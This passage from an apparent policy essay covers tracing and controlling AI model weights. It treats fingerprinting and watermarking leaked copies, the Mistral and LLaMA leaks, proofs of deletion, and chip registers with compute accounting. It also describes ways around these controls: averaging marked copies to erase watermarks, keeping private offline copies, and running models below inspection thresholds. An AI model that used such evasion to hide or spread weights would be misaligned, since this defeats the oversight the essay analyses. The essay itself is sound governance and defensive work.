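Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from published text alone, without querying it. Their simpler method needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts produce. A second method can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the model's training several times on reshuffled data. Repeating even 1% of a leading model's training would be expensive, so an investigator would probably use this method only with a particular suspect in mind.

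### Marking each copy

The tests so far can show that a file came from a certain model, but not whose copy it was. To show that, the developer has to make the copies slightly different before distributing them, which also gives each copy its own hash.

One way to identify an undeclared copy is to train secret question-and-answer pairs into the model beforehand. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) chose sensible but uncommon answers, so that memorising them would disturb the model as little as possible. They trained 24,576 such pairs into an 8-billion-parameter model with little loss of quality, and many pairs survived fine-tuning on other data. Developers want many pairs because anyone who sees one in a public dispute can then block that question.

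The number of matching answers also limits the risk of a false accusation. If the developer picks each answer at random from k unlikely candidates, the chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

where M is the number of questions asked and m the number of matches required. With k = 3 and 100 questions, requiring 50 matches gives a limit of about 0.4%. Requiring 80 matches lowers it to about 10⁻¹⁹.

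Training a separate version for every customer would be slow. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, November 2026) avoids this by preparing a set of small weight changes in advance. The method is for models that send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. A secret phrase makes the marked copy use particular experts, and the selection represents the customer's code. A code with eight positions and six possible symbols at each needs only 48 prepared changes, which can be combined in about 1.7 million ways.

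In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases with access to the weights, and in at least 98.8% using the model's next-word probabilities. *SEAL* (2025) hid longer signatures in a model's internal representations. After attacks that included fine-tuning, distillation, compression and merging, researchers with access to the weights misread an average of 0.95% of the bits. For a 64-bit signature, that is less than one wrong bit, whereas two random signatures would differ in about 32.

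Holders of different copies can work together to try to erase the marks. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) showed that averaging two marked copies of an image classifier kept its accuracy high but badly weakened the marks. Averaging needs no training data and little computing power. To counter it, they trained the marks to survive averaging and used a scoring system called a Tardos code.

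Each holder's copy gives its own assigned answers to a secret set of questions. When the suspect model gives an answer assigned to a share p of copies, every holder with that answer gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and everyone else loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 10%, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent holder matches one time in ten, so their score averages near zero. If the suspect model blends several holders' copies, the contributors' scores tend to rise, because the model often gives an answer assigned to one of them.

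Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models. Liu and colleagues also use Tardos codes, and their marks survive when customers average their copies together, up to a group size the developer chooses in advance. But they assume an attacker who lacks the resources for large-scale distillation and never obtains the unmarked original. A state might have those resources or obtain the original. The copies most worth marking are therefore the internal ones, including training snapshots, but developers would be least inclined to slow these down by marking them.

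### The Mistral leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users noticed that the model expected prompts in the same format as models from the French company Mistral, and that it did unusually well on tests. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantisation is a form of compression).

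Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was his company's. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the connection to Llama 2 from the weights alone. The probability of a coincidence was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for two unrelated models of the same size.

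The case is encouraging for tracing leaks because Mistral identified the customer quickly, even though compression had changed the file. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led to the customer or whether so few customers had the model that the source was obvious. Tracing the leak did not recover the model. Mensch did not publicly demand its removal, but commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution". According to VentureBeat, the files were still online when he confirmed the leak.

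Mistral also had the advantage that the leaker published the model where thousands of people could examine it, which a spy would not do.

### From identifying a copy to finding one

All these methods test whether a particular file is derived from a particular model, and given access, the results are now often reliable. An inspector can't use them to determine whether a copy exists anywhere, because the copy may be on a disk that nobody offers for testing.

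Searching the public sites is feasible. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and more than 60% of its models named no parent, according to figures cited by Bin Adil and Aamir. At two minutes per repository, scanning everything would take one computer 11 years, or a thousand computers about four days. The site could also scan new files as users upload them, including private ones. Scanning would catch careless leakers, people who publish a model out of conviction, and companies that rename someone else's model and offer it as their own.

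A mass search also needs a much lower false alarm rate than a check on one suspect. At a false alarm rate of 1%, scanning 2.9 million repositories for a single stolen model would produce about 29,000 false matches. A test that made no errors in 107 comparisons could still have a true rate as high as 2.8%, which would produce about 80,000. Many of these would be easy to discard because the model is the wrong size or handles images instead of text. For the rest, investigators could use a fast scan first and then apply the test by Zhu and colleagues. That test gives such extreme results for related models that making millions of comparisons hardly weakens the evidence.

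Investigators can also query models that companies offer as online services. But a leaker can share weights in a private group or in an encrypted archive, which a scanner can't read. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't have to publish anything. Gomes points out that cloud companies can't monitor the use of models that people run locally. If a copy is kept private and offline, investigators can't compare its files or query it through a service.

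If inspectors have the right to enter a data centre, they can compare every large readable file with the fingerprint of a registered model, which also detects altered copies. They would need keys to check encrypted files, and in a cloud data centre most keys would belong to customers unconnected to the investigation. Even with every key, they could find only the copies stored in that data centre.

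A search for undeclared copies of a model that finds nothing is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret enrichment plant, and that their methods would find such a plant 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. Now suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the state has a private copy of a model, and that a scan of public sites would reveal it 1% of the time. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls only to 9.9%.

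## After one copy has escaped: deletion, recall and counting the chips that run it

Sometimes an escaped copy appears on a public site, so nobody has to search for it. The developer can then ask people to delete their copies, but has no good way to check that they did. Governments can instead stop counting copies and count the chips that run them.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of the weights, a download in which everyone who receives pieces of a file also passes them on. Together, the four models took up about 235 gigabytes, so they fitted on one ordinary disk.

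A register of LLaMA copies could have been complete for about a week. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but these did not remove the copies on people's own disks. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented a fine-tuned version that cost less than $600 to make. That July, Meta let the public download the next generation, Llama 2.

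Many developers now publish their weights deliberately. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. Half an hour before the files appeared on Hugging Face, nearly 3,700 developers were already waiting for them, according to 李 (2026) in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*. If only one in a hundred finished the download, 37 copies were outside Moonshot's control almost immediately. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, published the same day, Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes and counted seven companies already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter.

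Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training after the initial run, so it is a derivative of a model that was already public. It has the same number of parameters as K3 and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei supports the model on Huawei AI chips, so people can run it without American hardware.

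Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model exist. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a page for an older family of models, showed 220,000 downloads for one version and 96,300 for another. Hugging Face's counter registers requests for a model's files, so it can count the same company's servers every night and miss a copy made from a colleague's disk. According to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), China's industry ministry puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, which is more than one per person on Earth, even though most people have never downloaded a model.

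Counting derivatives is no easier, because most models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model. Faizee reports in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a personal blog, that compressed versions of K3 appeared two days after its release.

If Moonshot discovered a serious danger in K3, it could still try to recall the model by taking down its own page and asking Hugging Face to remove reposted copies. It also has some power over large commercial hosts, because the licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. None of this affects someone who has the files and ignores the licence. Some people download models so that nobody can take them away, and 智东西's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”* quotes the founder of an American start-up who urged others to download K3 for this reason.

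The IAEA's founding statute lets the agency withdraw material it has supplied if a state breaks the rules. The state may refuse, but if it complies, it no longer has the material. Recalling model weights doesn't give the same assurance, because a state that returns a disk of weights may have kept a copy.

### When the duty to protect ends

The IAEA can stop safeguarding material that has been consumed or diluted, or that it decides has become "practicably irrecoverable". The agency applies the last condition strictly. It does not treat even spent fuel buried in a deep repository as irrecoverable, because a state could dig it up again.

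Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company has to maintain its security measures for a model's weights until they are publicly available for download or "securely deleted". Secure deletion is close to the nuclear idea of irrecoverable material, on which the IAEA ends safeguards because nobody can use it any more. Publication, by contrast, ends the company's duty once anyone can use the model.

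This is sensible for a security rule, because guards at Moonshot's data centre can't keep K3 from anyone who can download it from Hugging Face. But the danger can remain after the duty ends, whereas for diluted uranium the two more or less end together.

A private theft doesn't seem to end the duty, and it shouldn't. If one intelligence service has stolen a model, the developer can still keep it from criminals and other governments, at least until the thief passes it on. It is less clear whether a leak like LLaMA's ends the duty. The company hasn't released the weights, but they are available for download, and the natural reading is that the duty ends anyway.

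The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download, so each strong open release can exempt several closed models. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be for the IAEA to stop safeguarding plutonium because the public could buy it.

To apply the exemption, someone must decide which of two models is inferior. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. In another ranking, based on more than 17,500 real sessions with AI agents, K3.1 Pro came 13th among all models, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A company could argue for dropping its protection by choosing a test that supports its case. A cautious regulator would ask that the model be inferior in every dangerous ability, because a model that is mediocre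 at programming may still be unusually good at biology.

### What can be proved about deletion

Suppose a cloud company's contract with a developer ends, and the developer wants evidence that the company has erased its copy. Overwriting the disk is easy. Proving it to someone who can't inspect the disk is harder, but cryptographers have a method. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a proof of secure erasure in 2010, for small devices such as sensors:

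1. The verifier sends the device random data that fill its entire writable memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites everything that was there.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random key and asks for a hash computed from the key and the whole memory.
4. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy of the data and compares the two.

This works because nobody can compress random data. If the device still holds a gigabyte of hidden weights, it has no room for a gigabyte of the random data, and without that gigabyte it can't compute the right hash except by guessing. Later researchers found ways to fill the memory while sending less data, by having the device generate most of it with a calculation that needs a lot of memory.

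The verifier has to know how much a drive in a data centre can really hold. Solid-state drives contain spare memory that users can't normally reach, often 7% of their stated capacity or more. On a 30-terabyte drive, 7% is 2.1 terabytes, enough to hide all of Kimi K3. The drive must also be cut off from other machines during the test, or it could keep the weights and fetch the random data from elsewhere. The verifier can avoid both problems by watching someone shred the drive.

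Destroying a key is quicker. If a disk holds only encrypted weights and the only copy of the key is in a security module, erasing the key makes the weights unreadable. But the verifier then has to know that nobody copied the key before it was erased.

All these methods apply to a particular device. None can show that the cloud company has no second copy somewhere else, and a cleverer protocol could not do so either. Imagine an honest company that holds the only copy, follows the protocol and passes. A dishonest company first copies the weights to a disk in another building, then does exactly what the honest one did. The verifier receives the same messages in both cases, so

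P(pass | another copy exists) = P(pass | no other copy exists)

and passing the test tells the verifier nothing about other copies. The argument doesn't depend on how much computing power anyone has or on which codes they use. It needs only the fact that anyone who can read a string of ordinary bits can write it down twice before erasing it.

The verifier could avoid this conclusion with evidence from before the deletion. If the weights arrived encrypted, and trusted hardware decrypted them only inside itself and recorded every transfer, the company may never have had a chance to make a second copy. The proof then depends on the whole history of containment, of which the erasure is only the last step. No such history exists for K3, which anyone could download without trusted hardware.

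### Quantum copy-protection and certified deletion

Physicists proved in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a photon (a particle of light) prepared by someone who keeps the setting secret. Cryptographers have tried to use this limit in two ways that would help with model weights if the weights were quantum states.

Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy-protection in 2009. The developer would turn a program into a quantum state that the holder can run but can't turn into two states that both work. This can't protect a program that people can reconstruct from its answers, because they can write an ordinary version that can be copied. Distillation does something similar to language models, though imperfectly. In 2021, Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that copy-protection is also impossible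 for some programs that nobody can reconstruct from their answers. Researchers have working designs only for certain kinds of program, such as one that checks a password.

Certified deletion has a more modest aim. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a scheme in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that they have given up the chance to read it. In simplified form:

1. The sender prepares a series of photons. Some are polarised horizontally or vertically and carry the bits that encrypt the message. The others are polarised diagonally and serve as checks. The sender keeps the list of which is which.
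2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and sends back the results. This gives the right answer for the checks and destroys the encryption bits.
3. The sender compares the checks with the list.

A recipient who tries to keep the encryption bits by measuring horizontally and vertically has to guess the results of the checks. With 20 checks, the chance of getting them all right is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. If the results match, the recipient can't read the message even after getting the sender's list.

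The recipient must not have decrypted the message beforehand, but anyone running a model has to decrypt its weights. Ordinary chips store the weights as electrical charges that represent 0 or 1, which a circuit can read and copy any number of times. Protecting the weights while the model runs would require a quantum computer that could perform the model's hundreds of billions of operations for each token.

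Certified deletion might one day work for a sealed backup. A foreign inspectorate could hold an encrypted copy with its short key stored as photons or some other quantum state, then prove years later that it never used the key. But laboratories have so far kept such states intact only for hours, and a backup may need to last for years.

### Counting chips instead of copies

Even if nobody can recall the copies or prove that they are gone, inspectors can still look for the chips needed to run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium. Governments that controlled uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the paper argues that governments that know where advanced chips are can keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It recommends that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories,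 report suspicious sales to allies and check that obsolete chips have been taken out of service. New firmware could also make chips report their location.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend counting chips as well as guarding weights. The argument for counting chips becomes stronger once a model has escaped, because only hardware then limits how many instances the thief can run, so a state with a stolen model and 64 chips is a much smaller problem than one with the same model and 64,000 chips.

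Several safeguards tools that fail for weights also work again for chips:

| Tool | Copies of a model | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Still balances after a theft | A stolen chip is missing |
| Significant quantity | One copy | The number needed for a given use |
| Identity of items | All exact copies have the same hash | Each chip can have its own serial number and secret key |
| Seals and cameras | No later count makes up for a failure | Inspectors can count again |
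| End of safeguards | Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone | Inspectors can watch the chip being destroyed |

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and scraps 200. It should have 10,300. If inspectors find only 10,236, then

MUF = 10,000 + 500 − 200 − 10,236 = 64

and the operator has to say where the 64 chips went. Krawec's proposed hardware inventory would supply the opening figure. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they don't stick to pipes, and inspectors can use attestation to make sure that an empty case doesn't pass for a working chip.

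Counting shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides that problem into checking what an operator has declared and looking for what it has not. The undeclared part includes hidden data centres, secret work in known ones, and scattered chips that someone has linked together. Its six layers of verification are different ways of getting at both parts:

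- security features inside the chips, which record what they run
- devices on the cables between chips, which compare the traffic with the declared work
- sensors for power use and similar quantities, combined with repeating part of the declared work on trusted machines
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the intelligence services of other governments

Any of these six layers could in principle verify an agreement without the others, so a failure in one would not ruin the system. The three that rely on people could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and well-trained staff. Much of the technology for the other three has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

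The power sensors allow a material balance for computing. Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did from their power use, subtract the declared work and ask about the rest. Like a plutonium balance, it has measurement errors. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can estimate the work to within 2%, which is only a guess at what such sensors might achieve, the typical error equals 200 chips running all month. By the formula that nuclear accountants use, with a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the smallest diversion they could reliably detect would be

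3.29 × 200 ≈ 658 chips

More than ten groups of 64 chips could run an unauthorised model within that margin. Inspectors would get an exact count of the chips but only a rough estimate of their use.

### Chips for one user and for a million

A determined group could fit K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights into the memory of 20 H100s, but that would leave little room for the text the model is working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running the model, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

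A single patient user can run the model without any AI chips. At two bits per parameter, a compressed version takes up 700 gigabytes, which fits in the ordinary memory of a large server. For each token, the server has to read the 104 billion parameters in use, or 26 gigabytes. If its memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about 15 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read. The answers will be worse than the full model's, but this user will not show up in a register of AI chips.

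For a larger service, the number of chips depends on how fast they produce tokens. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token:

operations per token ≈ 2 × 104 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹¹

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at eight-bit precision, which would give nearly 10,000 tokens a second. Real services produce far fewer because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed tenth of the maximum, each chip would produce about 1,000 tokens a second. The true figure could be a few times higher or lower, depending on the software and the length of the texts.

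If a million people each ask ten questions a day and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, the service produces 20 billion tokens a day, or an average of 231,000 a second. If demand at the busiest hour is three times the average, the operator needs about 694 chips, or 704 in complete groups of 64. A million AI agents working nonstop at 50 tokens a second each would need far more.

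| Use of Kimi K3 | Tokens per second | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One user, compressed model on an ordinary server | Up to 15 | 0 |
| One user, full model on the recommended hardware | 50 | 64 |
| A million people, ten questions a day | 694,000 at the busiest hour | 704 |
| A million agents working continuously | 50 million | 50,000 |

Serving a million users takes only eleven times as many chips as serving one, because a single user leaves nearly all of the 64 chips' capacity idle. A criminal group with the same 64 chips could use that capacity to run about 1,280 agents at once. The last row describes an industrial site, which would draw 70 megawatts at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The 704 chips needed for a million users would draw only about 1 megawatt.

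### What a chip register would miss

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, so that ordinary research and business can stay private. On the figures above, even a service for a million people falls below that threshold. The threshold is reasonable for its intended purpose, which was to cover training and the running of large numbers of AI agents, but it excludes most of what a terrorist group might do with an escaped copy.

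Some attacks need little hardware. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for 400 chip-hours, or 64 chips for about six hours. No monthly balance would single out those six hours. Cloud companies could ask who is renting the chips, but a customer with a plausible business would probably pass that check.

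Lowering the threshold to 64 chips would bring in universities, hospitals and small companies. The agency would have to check what each of them runs, since 64 chips can serve an honest business or a criminal one. It would then be inspecting ordinary computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rightly aims to avoid.

Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the world's capacity to run AI agents. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times in the same period, so each unit of it did about 1.8 times as much AI work as a year earlier. If this continued for three years, a fixed limit would allow about 5.5 times as much work as at the start. Better models add to the effect. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about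 two years. An agency can adjust its limit for new chips, but it can't stop smaller models from gaining abilities that once required large ones.

The count must also include chips that people already own. The IAEA faced a similar problem in North Korea in 1992, when it received the country's first declaration of its nuclear material. Laboratory analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A chip carries no such physical record of how many others its owner has, although factory and sales records give a rough total for the world.

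This problem would shrink with time. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock keeps growing at the same rate and governments register every new chip from now on, the unregistered chips will make up

1 ÷ 2.5² = 16%

of the world's computing power after two years and about 6% after three. That would be good progress for an agency worried about a rival's largest projects. It is less reassuring about K3, because today's chips will run it just as well in three years, whatever share of the total they make up.

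Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of it. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI also appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. This scarcity makes it expensive to hide thousands of chips from a register, because their owner can't easily rent them out, but it also makes smuggling more profitable.

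Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for 83 of the groups Moonshot recommends for K3. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia, or about 100,000 chips at the same price. Both cases happened under export controls meant to stop them, but there was no worldwide register showing where each chip was supposed to be.

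### What to do about models that spread

Governments that accept these limits still disagree about what to do next. One view, which the EU code broadly follows, is that they should protect unreleased models, where security can still make a difference, and leave the rest alone. The value of this approach depends on how long a secret model stays ahead. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so on some tasks the lead is already small. A six-month delay is still useful if hospitals and software companies spend it repairing their systems, but it is close to worthless if nobody uses it.

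Another proposal is to let certain models run only on attested hardware. Gomes favours this because it could combine open distribution with some control. People could download the weights and run small experiments, but chips would do only a limited amount of work for unidentified software, which would prevent large secret deployments.

Gomes thinks that simple bans push people towards unsupervised services, and cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used banned AI tools. Office workers breaking company rules are weak evidence of how foreign governments would behave, but the mechanism is plausible.

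The proposal can't cover models like K3, whose unencrypted weights run on existing chips. It would also give whoever approves the software great power over what people may compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That would reduce the risk of abuse, but if the United States and China each held a veto, it might prevent enforcement when it was needed.

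The remaining view is that models will spread and societies should prepare for it. 李 describes a July 2026 open letter in which Nvidia and other companies argued that leading open and closed models should exist side by side. The signatories sell products that benefit from open models, but their case has other support. 人民日报 reports that a public AI programme in Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. For many other countries, a downloaded model may be the only one they can control.

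Preparing for the weights to spread means defending the likely targets of attack instead of the weights. In the Firefox test, GLM 5.3 worked out the attacks from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. Faster updates would have closed that gap, no matter who held the model. To guard against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the sequences of known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this kind of screening as a precedent for AI companies.

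Defence is much slower in biology than in software. A browser update can reach hundreds of millions of people in days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. So it seems reasonable to accept the spread of models that mainly help with hacking, but to apply much stricter security to any unreleased model that could help a novice cause an epidemic.
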